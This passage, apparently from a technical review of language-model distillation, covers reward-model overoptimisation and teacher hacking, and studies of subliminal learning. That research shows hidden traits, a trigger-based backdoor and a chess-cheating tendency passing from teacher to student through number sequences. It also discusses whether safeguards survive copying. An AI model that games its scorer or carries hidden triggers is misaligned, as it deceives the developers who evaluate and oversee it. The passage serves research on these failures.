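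A problem may also have several good next steps, but the loss penalizes any step other than the teacher's. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the teacher was stronger overall but the student's next step was better. Standard training would still push the student towards the teacher's step.

### Telling the student from the teacher

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) uses a test borrowed from cryptography to measure how closely a student resembles its teacher. A judge sees answers from both and has to say which is which. The judge's advantage is how far its accuracy is from the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so an accuracy of 60 per cent is an advantage of 0.10.

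The main student was a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and its teacher was a version with 3 billion. Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, such as coding, summaries and ambiguous requests, and set 1,000 aside for testing. The student learned from the teacher's answers to the other 4,000. Training used LoRA, which freezes the original model and adjusts a small set of added parameters.

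The similarity in meaning between the student's answers and the teacher's, by a standard measure, rose from 0.788 before training to 0.862 afterwards. The answers were already fairly similar because both models came from the same family. The judge, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Hasan counted only the cases in which it chose the same answer both times. Its advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081.

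The judge also became less consistent, making the same choice both times for 64 per cent of prompts before training and 53 per cent afterwards. If we treat the inconsistent cases as guesses, its advantage across all prompts fell from about 0.10 to 0.04. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical questions, coding and prompts with typos or other noise.

An advantage near zero would mean only that this judge could not tell the models apart on these prompts. A stronger judge, or one that could choose its own prompts, might do better. Hasan therefore defines indistinguishability relative to a particular set of prompts, number of queries, amount of computation and class of judges.

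### Choosing which questions to ask

Queries cost money, so a developer would like to use them on the prompts from which the student has most to learn. Hasan tested this by training a first student on 500 answers, then training further on the prompts where student and teacher disagreed most. One version searched all the prompts together, and another searched within each category to keep the mix balanced. The baseline was stratified random sampling, which picks prompts at random but keeps the categories in proportion. The table shows the similarity between the student's answers and the teacher's.

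| Queries | Stratified random | Most disagreement overall | Most disagreement within each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8338 | 0.8362 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.8451 | 0.8449 | 0.8455 |
| 2,000 | 0.8533 | 0.8515 | 0.8511 |
| 4,000 | 0.8625 | 0.8597 | 0.8615 |

Neither targeted method consistently beat random sampling. The first 500 random queries produced about 60 per cent of the total improvement, and after that the number of queries mattered more than how Hasan chose them.

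The last row gives a rough idea of the noise in these results. The training set had only 4,000 prompts, so at that budget all three methods should have used the same ones, yet their results differ by up to 0.0028. That is more than they differ at 1,000 or 2,000 queries, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from targeting, though it probably would have detected a large one.

Hasan suggests that the prompts with the most disagreement include many unusual cases, and that concentrating on them leaves ordinary ones uncovered. The test may also have favoured random sampling, because the test prompts had the same mix of categories as the random samples. Because the prompts were built from templates, many probably resembled one another, which leaves less to gain from choosing them carefully.

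This is consistent with the kart-driving experiment, in which the student needed help in places the expert's laps never reached. Hasan's student answered separate prompts from a fixed list, so its mistakes on one prompt didn't affect which prompts came next.

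## Experiments that use a copied evaluator as a reward

A student model that trains only on a teacher's answers gets no feedback on its own. An evaluator can provide that feedback, but reinforcement learning may need judgements of a million attempts or more. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that 7,000 judgements by GPT-5 cost about $15, so a million would cost more than $2,000. Developers can avoid most of that cost by training a smaller model to predict the evaluator's judgements and using it in the evaluator's place. Practitioners usually call this copied evaluator a reward model.

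The process has four steps:

1. The student writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. The evaluator scores the answers or picks the better one in each pair.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements.
4. The student writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback when people do the judging, and it is usually called training on AI feedback when another model does.

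Reward models often learn from preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the evaluator's choices.

A frozen copy of the evaluator stops learning before the student's training begins, so it has seen only the kinds of answer that the student wrote in step 1. Training then moves the student towards answers that the copy scores highly, including any kind it overrates. In chess, a player that overrates a move eventually loses the game and can learn from the loss. A student that writes essays gets no such correction unless the developer has the original evaluator judge the new essays.

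### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this problem with human judges would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained copies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

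They then optimised a student, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each copy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the student generates n answers and the copy selects the one it scores highest, without changing the student's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the copy's scores are used to update the student's parameters. In both cases the gold model scored the resulting answers, but its scores were not used in the optimisation.

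The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the copy's score kept rising. Gao and his co-authors called this overoptimisation. The gold score peaked higher when the copy was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, copies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance.

A larger student did not make the problem worse. A student with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and had less to gain, but its score peaked after about the same amount of change as the smaller student's.

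### The fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the student. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's new probability and q is its original probability. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence.

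The gain in gold score, R, was close to

R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants depend on the copy's size and training data. The first term in each formula describes the initial improvement, and the second the growing damage from the copy's errors.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the first formula.

| Distance d | Gain in gold score |
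|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5. It falls to zero at d = a/b = 10, and beyond that the student does worse than it did without optimisation. These constants are only illustrative. A distance of 5 means a KL divergence of 25, and best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach it. The largest experiment used 60,000 answers, for a distance of about 3.2.

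With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and disappears at log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times as large. But distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the student much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the copy, the results were more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

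The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by reducing the reward as the student's KL divergence from its starting point grows. In these experiments, this penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It kept the student closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher. Gao and his co-authors warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

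### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the copy can explain only part of the pattern. Suppose the copy's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both vary by the same amount from answer to answer. An answer with a high score is then likely to be good and also likely to have an error in its favor. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, average quality rises by 1 point for every 2-point increase in the copy's score, and never falls as the score increases.

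The expert's score for the student can fall only if the copy's errors get worse as the student moves away from the copy's training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the copy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

One remedy is to pause training periodically, have the evaluator judge the student's latest answers, and train a new copy on those judgments. DAgger similarly has the expert label the situations the student has reached. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning has lost its whole gain at d = 7.4, while four shorter rounds covering the same distance would end with a gain of 5.1. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that the constants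 stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Collecting more judgements at the start also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, copies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each copy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent, but the fitted curves also contain a constant, so the actual increase can differ. For the smallest copy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse for every copy.

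Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the logarithm is 5.3, so allowing a divergence above 5.3 can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would increase that threshold by only about 2.3.

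In both studies, a reward model served as the ground truth, so the experiments measure only the problems caused by using a copy in place of the original evaluator. Any difference between that evaluator and what people want would add to those problems.

### How well small judges copy large ones

A small model can copy a strong judge quite closely on a familiar task. *How2Everything* trained a model with 8 billion parameters to detect failures in how-to instructions, using 73,000 judgements from GPT-5. On a separate set labelled by people, the trained model agreed with GPT-5 90.5 per cent of the time and with the majority of the human labellers 80.5 per cent. It was about equally accurate on instructions with and without a failure.

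The team wanted a judge that could also serve as a reward. The copy's agreement with the expert on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence that it can do so, because reinforcement learning pushes the student towards answers that the copy overrates. Those answers may be rare in the test set but common by the end of training.

Copied judges have done worse on unfamiliar tasks. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that judges fine-tuned on a single task lost their ability to generalise and became "task-specific" classifiers. Classifiers of different designs trained on the same judgements agreed more with one another than with GPT-4. This suggests that they had fitted the peculiarities of their shared training data.

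Those judges started from models that are now old, and small models have since become better judges without any copying. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 judges on eight benchmarks. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no special training as a judge, matched the reference verdicts 89.6 per cent of the time, and a 4-billion-parameter model matched them 87.8 per cent of the time. The best judges scored 92 to 97 per cent in mathematics but only 76 to 80 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

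A developer today may therefore get a usable small judge without copying another evaluator, at least for answers that a calculation can check. The 2026 results don't show whether a recent model would still generalise after training to copy one judge on one task.

### Keeping the evaluator live

Sending every attempt to the original evaluator avoids the errors introduced by copying it. This requires only a text interface, through which the developer sends the teacher a prompt and the student's answer and asks for a grade. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent methods that derive feedback from text in this way. OVD uses scores that the teacher states in words, and ROPD builds a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt.

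GRPO, a common algorithm for learning from such grades, compares several answers to the same prompt. If four answers get 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10, their average is 6, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. If all four get 8, the student learns nothing from them. Grades out of ten produce many such ties, and each one still uses four queries.

A live evaluator can also be wrong. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three models. An "oracle" with 3 billion parameters represented the truth. A teacher with 800 million parameters learned from the oracle's answers, and a student with 250 million learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The paper defines teacher hacking as training in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the truth.

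Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers. On prompts outside the training data, the student's outputs kept getting closer to the teacher's, while their distance from the oracle's first shrank and then grew. Ordinary overfitting would have increased the distance from the teacher on those prompts. Teacher hacking did not appear when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training, and the damage was negligible after only one to three passes over the fixed set. For a fixed number of answers, one answer to each of many prompts worked better than several answers to fewer prompts.

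Developers can't normally measure the distance to the truth, but they may be able to spot teacher hacking from the distance to the teacher. In these experiments, that distance followed a steady power law with new answers but departed from it with the fixed set when teacher hacking appeared.

### When new answers are not enough

Later experiments produced a worse failure, even though the student kept writing new answers and a fixed teacher scored every one. Cui, Yan and colleagues (*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, 2026) trained students on competition mathematics. The reward for each token was the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. In one run, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, close to the teacher's 39.3. The failure occurred in another run, with a different student and teacher.

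| | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student's accuracy improved slightly, but nearly all its answers ran to the limit of about 8,000 tokens. The teacher hardly ever wrote such answers itself, yet even before training, it had scored the student's long, repetitive answers higher than the others.

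This can happen because the reward, averaged over the student's own choices, can't be above zero and reaches zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. Once a text has repeated the same sentence many times, almost any language model will predict another repetition, so student and teacher agree and the reward no longer measures the quality of the reasoning. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) tested this and found that sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63.

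Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding from training any answers that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Supervised training on good answers beforehand also helped. Tiapkin's student models all had such training first, which may be why they avoided the problem. Their tasks were also different, and included summarization and translation.

These experiments used token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. If the teacher instead grades quality, a long loop that makes the next token predictable won't necessarily get a high grade. Such a teacher may have other weaknesses, such as giving higher grades to long or confident text.

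The successful runs also show that such rewards may add little new ability. When Cui and colleagues let the untrained student try each problem hundreds of times, and up to 1,024 times on some, it solved every problem that the trained student could solve. Training had made correct answers more frequent but had not enabled the student to solve new problems.

Training on a teacher's scores can make a student less likely to take actions that work. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) studied students on multi-step tasks, focusing on actions that had led to success but that the teacher gave a low probability. Within five training updates, the student's average probability for these actions fell from 0.36 to 0.12. The reward was for agreement with the teacher, so it treated these successful actions the same way as mistakes.

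### Inferring a scorer from text

A developer who has only a saved collection of the teacher's answers has no grades or probabilities to learn from. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer on the text alone. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains the student and this scorer, called the discriminator, against each other. The discriminator learns to give the teacher's answers higher scores than the student's.

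For each prompt, the discriminator's loss is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(D_teacher − D_student)))),

where D is its score for an answer. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the assumption that the teacher's answer is always the better one. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69. The student trains on its own scores with GRPO, and the discriminator then trains on the student's new answers, so it never becomes a frozen copy.

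Ma and colleagues worked out that a perfect discriminator would score an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of writing it to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. If the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, while the student does the reverse, A scores higher than B by log 16, or about 2.8. If the student came to match the teacher, the two scores would be equal. GAD therefore rewards resemblance to the teacher, and it rewards quality only where the features that make the teacher's answers recognisable also make them better.

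Ye, Dong and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and GPT-5-Chat's answers to them. Before the main training, they trained the student and the discriminator on these answers for one round each. GPT-4o then wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and marked both its own answer and the student's. The score is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks added together, so 50 means equal marks. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a score of 49 means the student got about 7.7.

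| Student | Before training | Supervised training on GPT-5 answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, supervised training improved several students little or not at all, while GAD improved all of them. In nearly every comparison, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30 per cent of the time.

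The team also tested a frozen discriminator, trained on the student's answers before reinforcement learning began. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. With GAD, training remained stable for thousands of steps. This is direct evidence that updating the scorer prevents the failure Gao and colleagues measured, at least over a run of this length. However, the team chose which version of each student to report based on its GPT-4o score and whether its answers were an acceptable length. The reported scores are therefore somewhat inflated, and length may have needed monitoring with GAD too.

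The 14-billion-parameter student's score of 52.1 doesn't show that it had caught up with GPT-5. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that a student could impress human raters by imitating ChatGPT's style without gaining factual knowledge. GAD trains a student to be hard to tell from its teacher, so ratings of its chat answers could mislead in the same way. Tests with known answers would be better evidence of whether the student had caught up.

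Ma and colleagues at Meta ran GAD again with three other judges. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, GAD's average advantage over supervised training was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points with the three judges, compared with about 1.7 in the original results. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, it was 1.1, 2.4 and 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 originally. GAD did better than supervised training in all six comparisons, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge.

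They also improved the method by filling half of each training batch with comparisons from the previous 16 or so steps, because a discriminator that sees only the student's latest answers can forget mistakes that the student has temporarily stopped making. This added another 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. In one run, the discriminator did worse than chance at telling teacher from student once instead of six times.

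### SODA

GAD takes a lot of computation because it trains a second model and needs new answers from the student at every step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid both in *SODA*. They collect one answer to each prompt from the student before any training, pair it with the teacher's answer, and assume the teacher's is better. After brief supervised training on the teacher's answers, the student learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model.

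For each pair, DPO compares how much the probability of the two answers has changed since the supervised training ended:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ_teacher − Δ_student)))).

Δ is the change that training makes in the logarithm of an answer's probability, and β is a setting. At the start, Δ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.1, and the log-probability of the teacher's answer has risen by 5 while that of the student's old answer has fallen by 5, the loss is 0.31. β × Δ serves as each answer's reward, so the student in effect contains its own scorer.

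With the same teacher and test prompts, SODA equalled or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD, and SODA used 27 per cent less memory. The savings in time and memory are much clearer than the gain in quality. Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the earlier paper, so a small difference in set-up could account for much of the 0.9 points.

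Training worked better with the student's own old answers, because a student learns little from lowering the probability of mistakes it would never make. Replacing those answers with another model's lowered the scores of two 3-billion-parameter students by about 1 point, from 49.2 to 48.0 and from 49.1 to 48.2. Using deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered the scores further, to 47.7 and 46.9.

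Replacing the old answers with newer ones during training also lowered the scores, to between 47.4 and 48.5. Fresh answers helped in other experiments, but SODA has no evaluator to judge them. It labels every student answer as the worse one, and that label becomes less reliable as the student improves. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues don't recommend SODA for students with about 72 billion parameters or more, whose first answers may already rival the teacher's.

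Training without a separate reward model still risks overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the truth. Performance again rose and then fell as the student moved away from its starting point, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller students relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not solve the overoptimisation.

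## Unintended traits and missing safeguards in models trained on outputs

A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's answers usually wants it to learn something specific, such as skill at mathematics. The student may also pick up unintended traits, and it may fail to learn behaviour that the developer took for granted, such as the teacher's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

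### Preferences that travel through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, for instance by telling it that it loved owls in a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message). The teacher then continued lists of numbers. The team removed any answers that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student model came to prefer owls too. Code and written reasoning could also carry traits, and one of the traits the team tested was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

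*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and a student trained on 10,000 of those in the correct format. A control student trained on answers that the same model wrote when it did not have the trait. In one case, a student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control.

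A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Most of the numbers probably don't matter to the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect.

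Transfer was also uneven. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on sequences from teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. Single digits transmitted them better than three-digit numbers, though the team had expected the opposite because single digits leave less room for a signal.

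A student may pick up a trait similar to its teacher's rather than the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that preferred one colour often produced students that leaned towards a similar colour. Ordinary prose can also transmit preferences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and two of the five preferences it tested transferred strongly.

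### Why the student's starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. In the theorem, the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student's step can't make it worse at the task that gave the teacher its trait, and will usually make it slightly better.

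A model with two weights shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trait from outputs on unrelated inputs. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with weights of (1, 1). The teacher trains on the input (1, 0), which represents the trait, and its first weight rises to 1.5. The student then trains on the teacher's output for an unrelated input, (1, 2). The teacher's output is 3.5 and the student's is 3, so the error is 0.5. Training changes each of the student's weights by the step size times the error times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.05 and 1.1. The student's output on (1, 0), which it never trained on, rises from 1 to 1.05.

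Training on any other unrelated input (a, b) would change the first weight by 0.05a², which is never negative. But if the student had started with weights (1, 3), its output on (1, 0) would have been the same as before, while its output on (1, 2) would have been 7. The same training step would then have lowered its first weight to 0.65, further from the teacher's 1.5.

The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't give the size of the transfer, which is zero if a = 0. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined what happens over many steps in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. Their teacher was a language model with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to its internal activations to shift its behaviour. The student was the same model without the steering vector, and had to learn the vector from the teacher's number sequences.

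For a small vector Δ, the student's first step points roughly along FΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix, which here measures how strongly each part of the vector affects the model's next-token probabilities. Parts that hardly affect the numbers are almost missing from the first step, and the student recovers them only after long training. The student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when it learned from the teacher's full probabilities. With only the numbers the teacher had written, it fell well short even with tens of thousands of sequences, because long training also amplified the random noise in the teacher's choices. A developer who gets only text from a teacher should therefore expect weaker transfer of this kind, though not necessarily none.

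Real teachers usually get their trait from a prompt or from training, but the same explanation seems to apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations much as a steering vector does, and that the student learns a similar vector. Cancelling the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all of the effect.

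Their explanation is that the vector makes the model favour cats and also, through quirks of that particular model, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A copy of the model can match those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes the copy favour cats. A different model has different quirks. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vectors for the same traits to OLMo, another open model, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written under those traits.

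Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed the animal a model named as its favourite without using a teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers, but left out of the training loss the numbers they predicted would push the model away from a chosen animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models and even between training runs of one model. The result is preliminary, but it fits the idea that the link between numbers and animals is specific to each model.

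A shared starting model may not be necessary for traits to pass between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which this happened between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Ordinary distillation uses broad prompts, so this result could matter more in practice than the experiments with number sequences.

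### Skills and triggers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than liking owls, which a one-line prompt can produce. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 general instructions, after removing anything related to counting letters or spelling. In their best set-up, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2.

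In a version of the experiment with weaker transfer, the student reached 44.1 per cent, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after training on the control answers. Direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the skill.

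A steering vector made another teacher cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained only on its number sequences, using the teacher's probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for controls.

Training on the teacher's probabilities made a large difference in the hardest test. The teacher had learned to imitate a small neural network with random parameters, a function that could not have appeared in any student's earlier training. The answers of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38 per cent of the variation in that network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's answers and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. The answers of a student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation, though that student learned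 to give four numbers in the correct format, which the original model had almost never done.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences, along with the teachers' probabilities, answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. A student trained on the numbers alone reached 17.0 per cent at its best point, but needed 4.5 million sequences.

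The students acquired this rule without ever seeing the trigger. Training the French-speaking teachers had also slightly changed the numbers they wrote, so their ordinary outputs contained a trace of the rule. The loan classifier's backdoor would almost certainly not have passed to a student, because the classifier behaved exactly as before on ordinary applications.

### Conditions that remove the effect

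Most experiments on open models fine-tune the student with LoRA, which trains a set of added parameters. A setting called the rank limits how many independent directions these parameters can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that trait transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

Qwen originally named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them 1.0 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. These tests used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, the rank-32 student named wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time.

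Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The main reason to doubt that it is an artefact of LoRA is that Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, though OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Nobody has shown how often such transfer happens when a company distils a large model on varied data. Dubiński and colleagues present their results only as proof that complex traits can transfer.

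### Abilities that stay behind

Cloud also worked on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), which seems to have the opposite result. It studies unlearning, which means training a model to lose an unwanted ability. Standard methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

In one experiment, the team trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They trained a second, randomly initialized model, the student, to match the suppressed model's outputs. Both models then trained on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The suppressed model quickly recovered its Korean, while the student learned much more slowly. The team repeated the test with arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction but suppressing multiplication and division. In some cases the student learned the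 suppressed material almost as slowly as a model that had never been exposed to it.

The student's starting point also matters. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match a teacher that had learned only English. Its outputs became almost identical to the teacher's, yet it still relearned Korean quickly. A student that started from random parameters and matched the same teacher did not learn Korean quickly. The teacher had never learned Korean, so its outputs can't have supplied it, and the bilingual model had kept its earlier knowledge of the language.

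The two lines of research are therefore compatible. A copy of the teacher's base model has the same internal quirks, so matching small irregularities in the teacher's outputs can reproduce the change that caused them. A model that starts from random parameters doesn't share those quirks. The content also differs, since the student in the owl experiment already knew what owls were and needed only a small change to prefer them, while a student would have to learn Korean almost from nothing. In addition, the teacher's love of owls was active while it wrote its numbers, whereas unlearning had largely removed Korean from the suppressed model's outputs.

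Many real students start somewhere between a copy of the teacher and a model with random parameters. One example is an existing open model that a company trains on a rival's answers. Such a student is less likely than a copy to pick up the teacher's hidden quirks, but it will probably keep many of its earlier abilities, including any that the teacher's developer had suppressed in the teacher.

Training from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its parameters θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (complete replacement). More damage made the suppressed ability harder to restore, but the repair required more computation. At the method's strongest setting, the repaired model was as robust as one retrained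 without the unwanted data, and producing it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

The advantage was less clear in a more realistic test, in which the team tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. The method made the knowledge harder to restore but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in its original training.

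### Judges that favour related students

Even a trait that isn't hidden can distort an evaluation. Developers often use the same language model, or related ones, to write a student's training data and to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges were biased towards students trained on data from related models. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some kinds of question, and was hard to detect where the judgement was subjective.

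A judge's favouritism towards related models could affect some of the results for training on AI feedback. GPT-4o graded the students that GAD had trained on answers from GPT-5-Chat, another OpenAI model. Any favouritism would not obviously help GAD over supervised training, because both kinds of student learned from the same teacher, but it could exaggerate how much either method improved the original model. Judges from unrelated developers, or tests with known answers, would reduce the problem.

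### Whether safeguards survive

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of copying its Claude models. It wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and later, less strongly, that they are "unlikely to retain" their teacher's safeguards. The post includes no measurements of the copied models.

A student model is likely to lack some of its teacher's safeguards. Some are separate programs, such as filters that check requests, and a student can't learn these by imitating answers. The student will learn the teacher's own refusals only if the training data include them, and a developer who collects answers about mathematics and code will collect few refusals. The chess student had a similar gap because it never saw a score for an illegal move. However, a language model may already have learned to refuse harmful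 requests before distillation, in which case it will keep refusing them unless the new training erodes that behavior.

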